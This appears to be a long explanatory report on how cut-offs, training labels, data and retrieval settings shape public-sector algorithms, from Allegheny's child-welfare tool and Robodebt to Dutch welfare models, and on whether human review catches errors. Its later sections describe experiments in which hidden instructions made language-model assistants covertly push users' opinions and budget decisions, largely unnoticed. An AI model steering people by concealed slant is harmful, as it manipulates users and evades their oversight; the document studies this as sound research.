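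Mistakes here are much more serious than in most fraud cases. *AI Mismatches* (2025), a paper on spotting such problems before development, notes that a false positive can separate a family unjustly and a false negative can end in a child's death. According to the county's own research summary (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024), the investigators who take over a case never see the score, which limits the first danger. A wrongful flag then leads directly only to an investigation, though that is itself distressing. In the ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*, a lawyer for one couple says a caseworker told them the machine had labelled them high-risk.

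The tool converts a child's probability into a score from 1 to 20 by ranking, and the cut-off applies to that score. Each score covers 5% of the developers' child records from 2010 to 2014, so a 20 means that a child's estimated risk is in the top 5%. A cut-off of 18 therefore picks out the top 15% of children, but it does not specify how likely removal is. Courts remove fewer than half of the children who score 20. By the formula above, flagging such a child makes sense only if missing a child in danger is worse than investigating a family needlessly. Nearly everyone would agree that it is, but the score does not show how much worse the county considers it.

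The tool then applies the highest score of any child in the report to the whole household. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes a "high-risk protocol" for households where the highest score was above 17 and a child of 16 or younger was involved. The cut-off covers only 15% of children, but 24% of reports met this test because one high-scoring child is enough to flag a household.

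The county used to call this result a "mandatory screen-in", but it works as a strong default. The software pre-selects an investigation, and a supervisor who disagrees has to override it and, under the 2019 rules, give written reasons. An early study found that supervisors overrode about a quarter of these cases. Staff see the high-risk label instead of the number. A "low-risk protocol" pre-selects closing the report. In 2019 it applied when the highest score was below 11 and every child was at least 12, which was true of 4% of reports. Later the county raised the score limit to 12 and lowered the age to seven. A report with a highest score of 11 and a youngest child aged eight used to have no default, but now the software pre-selects closing it. The county says that its leadership drove such changes, with input from frontline staff and its own data analysis.

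The defaults set for very high and very low scores may matter more than the scores in between. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded middling scores but paid attention to very high or very low ones. They seldom changed a decision to match even those scores.

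### What the 2023 audit found, and the replies

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit organisation, obtained data and model weights from the county and published an audit, *The Devil is in the Details*, in 2023. The audit treats the grouping of scores as a policy choice and illustrates it with an imaginary family whose three children, aged 5, 10 and 15, score 5, 10 and 18. The hotline report concerns only the youngest. The screen could show all three scores, only the youngest child's 5, or only the highest, 18. Under the county's rule, the family is high-risk.

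The audit applied several such rules to the same records. When each child was scored separately, the shares of Black and non-Black families were similar at nearly every level. The household rule classified 33% of Black households as high-risk, compared with 20% of other households. Family size did not explain the gap, because Black households also scored higher on average than non-Black households with the same number of children. The developers had mostly tested the tool's accuracy child by child, although staff use it household by household. When tested by household, the tool sometimes did worse and showed larger racial differences.

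*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, used a similar tool, but its screen lists every child's score. The highest score is still the most prominent, but the screen also shows how often children at each score end up in foster care, so staff can turn a ranking back into a probability.

The audit mainly used old records and a version of the tool that the county had already replaced, though the auditors believed that several of the same design choices remained. It also did not establish which rule finds the most children in danger. The obvious argument for a household rule is that a parent who endangers one child may endanger the others. The county also required staff to assess every child in a report long before it had the tool.

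The ACLU asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none when it published. *Here's how an AI tool may flag parents with disabilities*, by Ho and Burke of the Associated Press, reports that a county spokesman also declined to answer detailed questions about such criticisms. The reporters also asked the developers about a footnote in which they had called a different cut-off "rather arbitrary but based on trial and error". That cut-off decided which facts about families entered the model. The developers replied that the footnote referred to their exploration of more than 800 variables over five years earlier. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who developed the tool with Vaithianathan, told the ABA Journal, "The tool is advisory only."

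The county answered more fully in its 2024 research summary, arguing that the tool has reduced racial disparities. Before the tool, staff investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and closed a quarter of the highest-risk ones. According to a study cited in the summary, the gap between Black and white children in investigation rates for the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points after the tool was introduced. Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, who had built the tool, wrote that study with one other researcher. Stanford researchers working under a county contract used a different method and found a smaller effect, a 32% fall in the overall gap in investigations.

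These findings are compatible with the audit, because the county compared decisions made with the tool to decisions made without it, while the audit compared the tool to versions of itself with other rules. A tool can improve on what staff did before and still treat Black families worse than another design would. The county has the data to test whether this is true of its tool, and says in its summary that it may change how scores appear on screen.

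The tool still appeared to be in use in October 2026, based on the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. The couple's lawyer told the ABA Journal that the US Justice Department had opened an investigation in February 2023 into possible discrimination against disabled parents. That complaint concerns the data behind the score more than the cut-off.

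### The 80% setting in the House of Commons

The British House of Commons has begun to apply a cut-off score to its own members' written questions. Members send ministers thousands of these questions, and clerks in the Table Office check each one against the rules of the House. One rule forbids repeating a question that a minister has already answered, unless circumstances have changed. In May 2026 the office's software gained an AI feature that lists earlier questions at least 80% similar to a new one, according to an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026).

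A clerk who thinks a question breaks the rules "cards" it, which means inviting the member to discuss it. Farrah Bhatti, who runs the Table Office, told the House of Commons Procedure Committee in June (*Oral evidence*, 2026) that members usually then withdraw duplicates. On one day, seven of one member's 16 questions repeated that member's own earlier ones.

If the office raised the cut-off to 95%, the list would contain little except near-copies. Members would be more likely to get reworded old questions through, and civil servants would answer them twice. At 60%, the list would catch more reworded repeats, but also many questions that merely look alike. "How many patients in Kent waited over a year for a hip operation?" and the same question about Essex share almost all their words but ask for different facts. Clerks would have to read more of these pairs and might card some legitimate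 questions by mistake. The office cannot yet use the cost formula to set the cut-off, because 80% similarity does not mean an 80% chance that a question is a duplicate. It would first have to check a sample of pairs at each similarity level and count the real duplicates.

Kevin Hollinrake, a Conservative member, asked the House of Commons Commission, which runs the House's administration, how it had assessed the feature's accuracy. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026), gave no error rates. It said that clerks found the feature helpful for spotting identical or nearly identical text and still used the older search tools, and that staff were responsible for reviewing the questions and deciding whether the rule applied. The Table Office offered to demonstrate the feature to any interested member.

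Human review deals with false positives fairly well, since a clerk can see at once that a question about Kent does not repeat one about Essex. It is less effective against false negatives, because when the list misses a repeat, the clerk reading it has to remember the earlier question or search for it, and has little time to do so. Nick Beech, the office's acting deputy head, told the committee that a decade ago his manager considered 30 good questions a decent contribution from one clerk, and that the number was now 130. A missed repeat does little damage beyond extra work for a government department.

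The clerks' discretion has so far affected members more than the software easily could. Under unchanged rules, the share of questions they carded fell from 25% to 15% in the 2024–26 session and 6% in the current one. Beech called this a "conscious management choice" in response to the growing number of questions. He told the committee that the clerks would gladly apply different rules on duplicates if members wanted them. The 80% figure is not in those rules, so the office can change it without a vote.

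## How the choice of data shapes the answer

The data determines the order in which a system ranks people, and a threshold determines how far down that ranking the system flags them. In a system that scores people, the builder chooses what the system learns to predict and which facts about each person it uses. In a tool built on a language model, the builder chooses which documents the tool can search.

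### Predicting cost in place of need

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are scarce, so many hospitals and insurers use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) tested one widely used product on the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

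The hospital automatically put forward patients whose scores were in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8. The researchers simulated a fairer list by replacing healthier white patients above the line with sicker Black patients below it, until those on either side were equally ill. The Black share of the list rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors could also enrol patients with lower scores, but this reduced the disparity only slightly.

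The software did not use race. The gap came from the label, the outcome a system learns to predict from past records. Here the label was the next year's medical spending, which the manufacturer used as a proxy for health need. The software predicted spending well, and Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, mainly because they received less care, so at the same predicted cost they were sicker. Ordinary checks would not have revealed this. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, a later analysis of the case, argues that a conventional validity test would have approved cost as a reliable measure.

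Spending was a defensible choice, since the programmes exist partly to save money and most of the industry used the same label. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on the same data, each to predict a different outcome. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted flare-ups of chronic illness. Each model also predicted the other two outcomes reasonably well, so an engineer comparing accuracy figures would have had little reason to worry about which to use. But predicting flare-ups instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group, and the choice of outcome depends on whether the programme is mainly for saving money or for treating the sickest.

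The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. Working with the researchers, it tried a label that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients with the same scores as white patients by 84%. FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* reported that New York's health and financial regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, the company behind the software, demanding that it show the product was not discriminatory or stop using it. Yet Obermeyer (2024) told a US Senate committee in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* that many of the biased algorithms were still in use. He proposed that public insurance programmes refuse to pay for software sold as a predictor of health need if it actually predicts cost. An agency could apply that rule without seeing the code,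 because it would only need to know the label.

### The facts about a claimant: Rotterdam and Amsterdam

From 2017 to 2021 the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model, built with help from the consultancy Accenture, to choose which of its 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and its code through records requests, and got the training data because the city had accidentally left it in the source code of a web file. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes its findings. On average, the city investigated the 1,000 people with the highest scores each year. Some had only their documents checked, while others had home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes.

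The model used 315 variables, including age, gender, neighbourhood and the length of a person's current or last relationship. About 20 concerned language, and others recorded caseworkers' opinions, including comments on a person's appearance. A caseworker might note a client's low self-esteem to help, but Lighthouse Reports (2023) found that the model treated such a note as grounds for suspicion. People with poor Dutch were less likely to have comments in fields such as "attitude", and the missing comments slightly raised the score of a typical migrant worker.

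To test the effect of a characteristic, the journalists changed it for everyone in a copy of the data and scored the result. People were 2.2 times as likely to score above the cut-off when their Dutch was recorded as poor as when it was recorded as good. A profile of a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to score above it as one of a single Dutch man. The tests could not establish whether the higher scores were wrong, because the city withheld the records of who had broken the rules. In the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50% better at finding fraud than random selection, and the AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell called its performance "essentially random guessing".

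The training data help to explain this. They came from people the city had already investigated, some at random and others after anonymous tips or in sweeps of one group, such as young men in a particular neighbourhood. About half had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample. Only 52 were under 27, whereas a representative set would have included about 880, yet age affected the score more than any other variable. The label covered both honest mistakes and deliberate fraud.

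The city was responsible for this error despite Accenture's involvement, since it retrained the model every year and changed its variables four times. The code included a script for checking whether the model flagged some groups too often, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it. The city suspended the model in 2021, after government-backed auditors had criticised it, and later acknowledged that using language as a stand-in for migrant background was unacceptable.

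Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for further investigation. It had 15 variables, none of which stated a person's gender or nationality, and staff could inspect how each one affected the score. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, the developers changed the system after a council representing welfare claimants identified variables that might discriminate. They also tested it on about a year's applications without consequences for the applicants.

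Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results, which depended on how the city measured fairness:

| First version of Smart Check | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

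The second row suggests that the model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants, and the third that it was unfair to Dutch ones. When groups differ in how often their applications really need checking, no adjustment can equalise all these measures at once. Amsterdam made a deliberate political choice to equalise the second row, so that the burden of needless investigations would fall evenly.

The developers then reweighted the past cases and retrained the model. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western nationalities. Among the rest, they did the reverse. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared.

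From June to August 2023 the city used the new version on every incoming application, and the bias came back in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations, although the aim had been fewer, and was barely better than the old process at finding applications worth investigating. The extra investigations probably happened because the cut-off of 0.56 was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas staff had normally flagged about 7% of people. The reversed bias is harder to explain, but perhaps a correction that fitted one year's applicants did not fit the next year's.

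Amsterdam shelved Smart Check in November 2023. According to the city's research site, the pilot did well on the chosen measures and ended because of the city council's concerns, whereas Lighthouse Reports presents the figures as the reason. Both accounts may be partly true. The case suggests that careful technical staff can remove a bias they have measured but can't promise that the result will hold for the next batch of cases.

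### Robodebt and who was to blame

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that the blame for bad data can lie well outside the technical team. The government launched it in 2015 to recover welfare overpayments going back to 2010. People on benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, but the tax office's records gave income over longer periods. The scheme therefore used income averaging, which spreads a year's income evenly over its 26 fortnights.

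Suppose someone earns $26,000 between July and December, then loses the job and claims benefits from January to June. At the invented rates used here, the benefit is $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. The claimant truthfully reports no earnings for 13 fortnights and receives $6,500. Averaging the $26,000 over the whole year gives an income of $1,000 a fortnight, which would have entitled the claimant to only $50 a fortnight. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of $450 a fortnight, or $5,850 in all, although the claimant owes nothing. Averaging would give the right answer for someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight, so it is least accurate for people with irregular work, who are also likely to need benefits for part of a year.

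The scheme wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023). According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's banking regulator, APRA, it had drawn heavy criticism by the end of 2016 but kept raising debts based on averaging alone until November 2019. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful that year. A 2020 settlement with the victims came to $1.2 billion.

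Anyone, not just a programmer, could have found the flaw in the Robodebt formula by working through it by hand. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, traced the scheme to a proposal from the Department of Human Services, which the social services minister put forward as a budget measure. The report's preface, which the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, criticises "the lengths to which public servants were prepared to go" to help ministers find savings. It also describes dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

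The findings on individuals were just as severe. Annette Musolino, a senior lawyer in the department, had learned that the legal case for averaging was weak. The commission found that she did not warn executives how great the risk was or tell them to get independent advice, "because she knew that such advice was unwanted by them" (InQld, 2023). It also found that Renée Leon, the former department head, took some actions in a key test case to avoid scrutiny of the scheme. Stuart Robert, a minister who defended the scheme in public, had cited figures on the accuracy of the debts "which he knew could not be right", the commission found, according to the Goulburn Post. Robert replied that he was the minister who had worked hard to get the legal advice and close the scheme.

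Better engineering would not have made Robodebt's averaging lawful. The makers of the hospital software apparently did not notice the harm it was doing, and an outside test was enough to get them to discuss it. With Robodebt, people in authority had been warned and kept going, so they would have learned little from a test showing that the debts were wrong. Rules that apply only to engineers would therefore miss cases like Robodebt.

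### How retrieval picks what a model reads

The builder of a retrieval tool makes choices at four steps, and each can remove a document from the answer.

The first choice is which documents go into the collection that the AI searches. Someone decides whether it holds only the ministry's own papers or also those of auditors, academics and opponents, and whether it keeps old versions. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026), guidance for policymakers, points out that these tools can search more text than a team could read. A team is therefore unlikely to notice what is missing. Adding everything can also cause the search to miss relevant text. *CLASH* (2026), a study of software that looks for contradictions between policies, loaded one set of personnel policies with their preambles and revision histories. The first 20 search results then contained only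 20% of the clauses they should have.

The software next splits each document into passages, because searching and reading short pieces is cheaper. If the cut falls between a rule and its exception, the model may receive one without the other. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), 23 of 500 test questions became unanswerable before any search took place when passages were short, compared with three when they were longer. (DOGE's review of Veterans Affairs contracts skipped searching altogether and took the first 10,000 characters.)

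The third step is ranking. A typical system turns the question and every passage into long lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and puts the passages whose lists are closest to the question's at the top. A passage that repeats the question's wording may rank above a more important one that uses different terms. Builders can also make the system favour recent or official documents.

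Finally, the builder decides how many passages the model receives. A larger set is more likely to include the right passage, but it also gives the model more to sort through. In the same 2026 analysis, the share of searches that found the right evidence rose from 73% with two passages to 83% with five, yet the answers were best with three. Bennani (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, found that quality dropped once a small model received more than about 2,500 tokens. Larger current models can probably handle much more. But even ten passages may come from few sources. In *Cartridges at Scale* (2026), ten passages drawn from collections of long documents came from only four or five documents on average.

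Retrieval is worth this trouble because it can make answers more accurate. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Reliable Interpretation of Radio Regulations* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about radio rules was 59.0% unaided, 59.6% with the full documents and 70.9% with selected passages. The search worked best with seven passages of 700 words each. That is several times the length at which Bennani saw quality fall, so a setting that suits one collection and model may not suit another.

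### One question, two collections

In this invented example, a transport minister must decide whether to extend a trial of free bus travel for under-18s nationwide. An adviser asks the department's tool, "What were the results of the free bus travel trial?" The model and system prompt are the same in both cases.

| | Collection 1 | Collection 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The ministry's evaluation and press releases | The same, plus an audit report and a university survey |
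| Briefing | Young people made 40% more bus journeys during the trial. It cost £12 million, as planned, and 85% of users were satisfied. | Young people made 40% more bus journeys during the trial, but most of the extra trips replaced walking or cycling. It cost £12 million, plus £7 million in payments to bus companies from another budget. |

As with the two summaries of the insulation bill, every statement in both briefings is true. The first gives the minister little reason to hesitate, while the second could lead the minister to ask whether the trial achieved anything useful and what it would cost nationally. The person who loaded the collection may simply have had easier access to the ministry's own files.

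Adding the audit report to the collection may not change the briefing. Suppose the ministry's evaluation runs to 200 pages and mentions "free bus travel" on most of them, while the auditors write about "concessionary fares". If the tool passes on only three passages, all three may come from the evaluation, and the briefing will be the same as it was without the audit report. An adviser who checked the collection would find the audit report there and might assume that the tool had used it. The builder could limit the number of passages from any one document, or reserve a place for each type of source, which would mean deciding which types get one.

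### How far the sources move the answer

Experiments suggest that the example is realistic. In *MillStone*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) asked nine models neutrally worded questions about contentious American issues and varied the arguments the models received, which came from an educational site run by the Encyclopaedia Britannica. On whether to take down historic statues, Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split when given no arguments. It favoured removal every time when given only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97% of the time when given only arguments against.

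A single dissenting document could also have a large effect. When Llama 3.1 405B was given only criticism of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, it opposed the law in every trial. Adding one argument in the law's favour reduced this to 6.7% of trials. Eight of the nine models had at least one issue on which a single argument shifted their position by more than half. So leaving one report out of a collection can change the answer more than its share of the pages would suggest.

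The typical effect was smaller than in these cases. The five models that answered questions on all 107 issues scored between 5 and 7 out of 100 for how readily they changed sides, though the score gives most weight to balanced sets of arguments, which should move a model least. On many issues the models favoured one side so strongly that the documents made little difference. The test also forced them to choose a side, whereas a briefing tool can report a disagreement.

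Even when the sources are balanced, the model still chooses what to use from them. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave models one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning news article for each question. An AI system, which agreed only moderately with human judges, marked facts as slanted if they appeared on only one side and could sway a reader, even if they were true. Across eight open models, the answers repeated between 41% and 66% of each side's slanted facts. Telling one model to be neutral cut the slanted share of its answers from 10% to under 7%, but also cut their coverage of the neutral information from 54% to 43%. Newer and larger versions did no better, although the study did not include today's leading models.

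Repeating slanted facts is sometimes acceptable. A minister may want to know each side's favourite figures, provided the briefing attributes them. An instruction to be neutral does not cover this, so the builder would have to request it in the prompt.

An agency can test for these effects with little effort by putting the same 50 questions to its tool with a few different collections and passage limits, then asking officials which differences in the answers would have changed their advice. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026), a study of questions about AI policy, is a reason to compare the finished answers as well as the search results. In daily use an adviser has much less information, because even a good tool shows the passages behind each statement but not usually the one that ranked just below the limit.

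## Whether human reviewers notice and correct the steering

When asked about the hidden settings of their systems, public bodies tend to say that a person decides. The Home Office said this about its asylum tools, the Department of Veterans Affairs about DOGE's contract list, and the House of Commons about the clerks' duplicate finder. Many laws rest on the same idea. Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance papers and similar documents that call for a person to oversee public-sector algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress the discretion of the official who uses the tool, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

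Such rules protect people only if the official can tell when an output is wrong or slanted, and then does something about it.

### How review fails

The best-known failure is automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine and check less carefully than one would without it. It can lead to an omission error, in which someone does nothing because the system raised no alert, as when a Commons clerk lets a repeated question through because the software didn't list the earlier one. It can also lead to a commission error, in which someone follows the system's advice despite contradictory evidence. Green cites research on London police officers, who judged live facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces some of this bias, but it persists even when staff are explicitly told to verify the system's output.

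People may also follow advice selectively, accepting it when it fits a stereotype and doubting it when it doesn't. Three experiments in the Netherlands tested for this and for automation bias. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher, and were told that either an algorithm or a human expert had made it. They followed the algorithm no more than the expert in the first experiment, with 605 people, or the second, with 904. But in the second, participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether it was attributed to the algorithm or the expert.

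The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither effect. The researchers suspected that officials were on their guard because of a recent scandal over childcare benefits, in which the Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. The lack of automation bias is only limited reassurance, because the experiments compared two advisers and could not distinguish people who defer heavily to both from people who defer to neither.

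American judges show something like selective adherence in real cases. According to the studies Green cites, they often override a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

Earlier research, reviewed in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), suggests that complex tasks and time pressure increase over-reliance on software. Both are normal in the offices that buy these tools. Agencies introduce the tools to save time, so an official who rechecks everything loses the time saved. AlgorithmWatch's *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, a set of guidelines for politicians, advisers and officials, calls for more careful checks and proper support for them.

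Even a reviewer with plenty of time can miss what the system never displayed, such as the rent increases that the first summary of the insulation bill left out. Scores can also narrow attention. Green cites experiments with simulated court decisions in which judges, law students and members of the public, without realising it, gave more weight to risk relative to the other factors they were supposed to consider when they had a risk score.

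### Experiments with a slanted assistant

The experiments that most resemble steering by a hidden system prompt began with writing assistants. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their sentences. Before each suggestion, the software added an instruction that participants never saw. For some participants the instruction was to argue that social media was good, and for others that it was bad. The researchers had to repeat the instruction close to the latest sentence, because the model otherwise drifted towards whatever the participant was already arguing.

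Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, yet those with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that social media was good. In a survey afterwards, 45% of the favourable-assistant group said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. The effect size was 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one, both small by the usual conventions. Few participants noticed the slant. Only 30% of those whose own view conflicted with the assistant's suggestions said the suggestions lacked balance, as did 10% of those whose view matched them.

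The same laboratory at Cornell University published a larger follow-up in March 2026, with more than 2,500 participants, on topics such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale. About three-quarters called the suggestions reasonable and balanced. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that views shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words, and that a plain list of the same arguments had a weaker effect.

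*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible reason. People writing with an AI stopped searching their own memory for ideas and instead evaluated and developed the ones on the screen. If that is the reason, an adviser who drafts with an assistant may be more exposed to steering than one who reads a finished briefing, although the adviser who drafts probably feels more in control.

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, came nearer to an official's work. They recruited 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, and had each play a mayor who divides a budget among four services. Participants chose a split, sent it to a chatbot for feedback, discussed it and then made a final choice. Hidden instructions made the chatbot (GPT-3.5) liberal, conservative or neutral. These are the average changes among people whose chatbot leaned against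 their own party, in percentage points of the budget:

| Service | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans' services | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Four of these eight changes differed significantly from those of people who had the neutral chatbot: both education figures, the Democrats' figure for veterans and the Republicans' for public safety. The other four may be partly noise. Fisher and colleagues also found that all three chatbots used much the same persuasion techniques, such as appeals to values and authority, but stressed different aspects of the budget. The conservative version emphasized safety and the liberal one fairness. A reviewer looking for manipulative language would have found little difference between them.

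In a second task, the same participants asked the chatbot about obscure policies. On two policies that liberals tend to support, the neutral version, which had no deliberate slant, moved both Democrats and Republicans towards support. The liberal version moved them no further than the neutral version did.

It is unclear how far these results carry over to government. The instructions in the experiments were much blunter than most contractors would write, and GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are obsolete. Fisher and colleagues measured only immediate effects. Their participants and those of Jakesch and colleagues were online volunteers with nothing at stake, whereas a finance official can consult colleagues and earlier budgets and must answer to a minister. On the other hand, current models write more convincingly, and an official may use the same tool every day for years. Direct evidence on legislators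 is even scarcer. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* concentrated on officials, mainly in Germany and Switzerland, partly because transparency rules often reveal less about politicians and advisers outside government.

### When people resist

Recognising that a chatbot is biased may not protect people from its influence. In Fisher and colleagues' study, 54% of those with a slanted chatbot recognised the bias, and their views moved about as far as those of people who hadn't. The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but attitudes also shifted in the Cornell team's 2026 study, despite warnings. "We told people before, and after, to be careful", Mor Naaman, one of its researchers, told Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. A warning that a tool may be biased doesn't give the direction or size of the bias,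 so even a careful reader can't work out the correction.

Knowledge of AI did slightly better. Among Fisher and colleagues' Democrats, those who said they knew more about AI than most people were swayed less on one type of topic. This was only a correlation based on self-rated knowledge, and it was weak or absent elsewhere. A 2026 commentary in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, argued that expertise doesn't protect people from such influence. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) describes another approach in its title, but relying on an AI less helps only if people reject the right suggestions.

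Forming an opinion first gives some protection. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether 12 faces looked mostly sad or mostly happy, and then saw the answer of a biased AI. When the AI disagreed, they changed their answer only about 33% of the time. The mayors in Fisher and colleagues' study had also settled on a budget before the chatbot commented, and they still changed it, although the exercise practically invited them to revise.

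The best evidence of officials resisting a tool's errors comes from Allegheny County, where a technical fault made the child-welfare tool display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that hotline staff were less likely to follow the tool when the score it showed was wrong, even though overriding it took extra effort. Staff hear the allegation and can look up the family's history, so they had other information to check the score against. A slanted prompt is harder to catch this way, because a wrong score stands out among ordinary ones, while a prompt that always leaves out costs produces summaries that all look alike, and staff soon take them as normal.

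Having to answer for a decision may also reduce automation bias. The same paper cites research in which social accountability had this effect, and describes it as important for decision-makers who are elected or highly visible. Legislators fit that description, but most of the staff who read the summaries for them do not.

### Does a human check excuse a bad tool?

Green, then at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring people to catch an algorithm's faults makes matters worse, because they can't do so reliably. The requirement lets an agency adopt a tool that it would otherwise have had to fix or reject, and it shifts the blame to whoever makes the final decision. When Detroit police arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the three companies behind the system all blamed the investigators. The chief and the companies had chosen the system.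 Similarly, Austria's employment service praised its job-seeker algorithm as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected.

Green finds the same contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consult a risk score when sentencing. The court relied on the judge's discretion, and upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score is useful only if it is allowed to change a sentence, and then it needs to be good enough to do so. Green would therefore require an agency to justify in writing why it needs an algorithm and to give evidence that the proposed human check works. He would bar the agency from using the tool until the public had reviewed and approved that justification.

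Several findings count against the bleakest version of this view. Green acknowledges that the Allegheny result is an exception, and the Dutch experiments did not find that people trust algorithms more than human experts. In *How Ensembling AI and Public Managers Improves Decision-Making*, public managers and an AI assessed 2,000 real job candidates, and the results suggest that combining their judgements may reduce ethnic bias. This differs from review because the manager's judgement counts separately instead of serving as a check on the AI's. The evidence for the prediction about blame is also mixed. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy ran two survey experiments on representative American samples to test whether a judge attracts more or less blame by agreeing or disagreeing with an algorithm, and found no support for the effects that ethicists had feared. Reviewers who override an algorithm may therefore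 face less public blame than Green's account implies. The experiments do not show how a supplier or a superior would react, which was the problem in Detroit.

Much of Green's evidence also concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Software often beats people at these, and it makes little sense to ask the less accurate forecaster to correct the more accurate one. Summaries are different because an experienced parliamentary clerk who has read a bill may judge better than any model what members need to know about it.

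A weakness of Green's alternative is that public approval happens once, while an engineer can change a prompt or a threshold the following week. Public approval would have caught Robodebt's averaging formula if the department had described it honestly. It would offer less protection against a reworded sentence in a system prompt, so somebody still has to check the system's output from day to day.

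### How much review

Legislatures are debating how much human review to require, and *From Shadow to Institutional AI* (Rey, 2026) describes two opposing approaches. Mark Egge, a self-described "AI evangelist", told US state legislators at their annual summit in Chicago in July 2026 that blanket requirements for human review were becoming outdated, and that review should increase with the stakes of the decision. Rey, who had asked Egge to elaborate, takes this to mean that fewer decisions would need review each year as the systems build up a track record. Chile's Chamber of Deputies, by contrast, requires all its institutional documents to carry a colour-coded declaration of how far AI was involved. A fully automated document loses its institutional value, so nobody can cite it as an official source, even if it is accurate.

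A simple calculation supports Egge. Suppose an office has three hours a day to review 200 outputs. Reviewing them all equally allows 54 seconds each, which is enough to spot a spelling mistake but probably not steering. Reviewing only the 20 that matter most allows nine minutes each.

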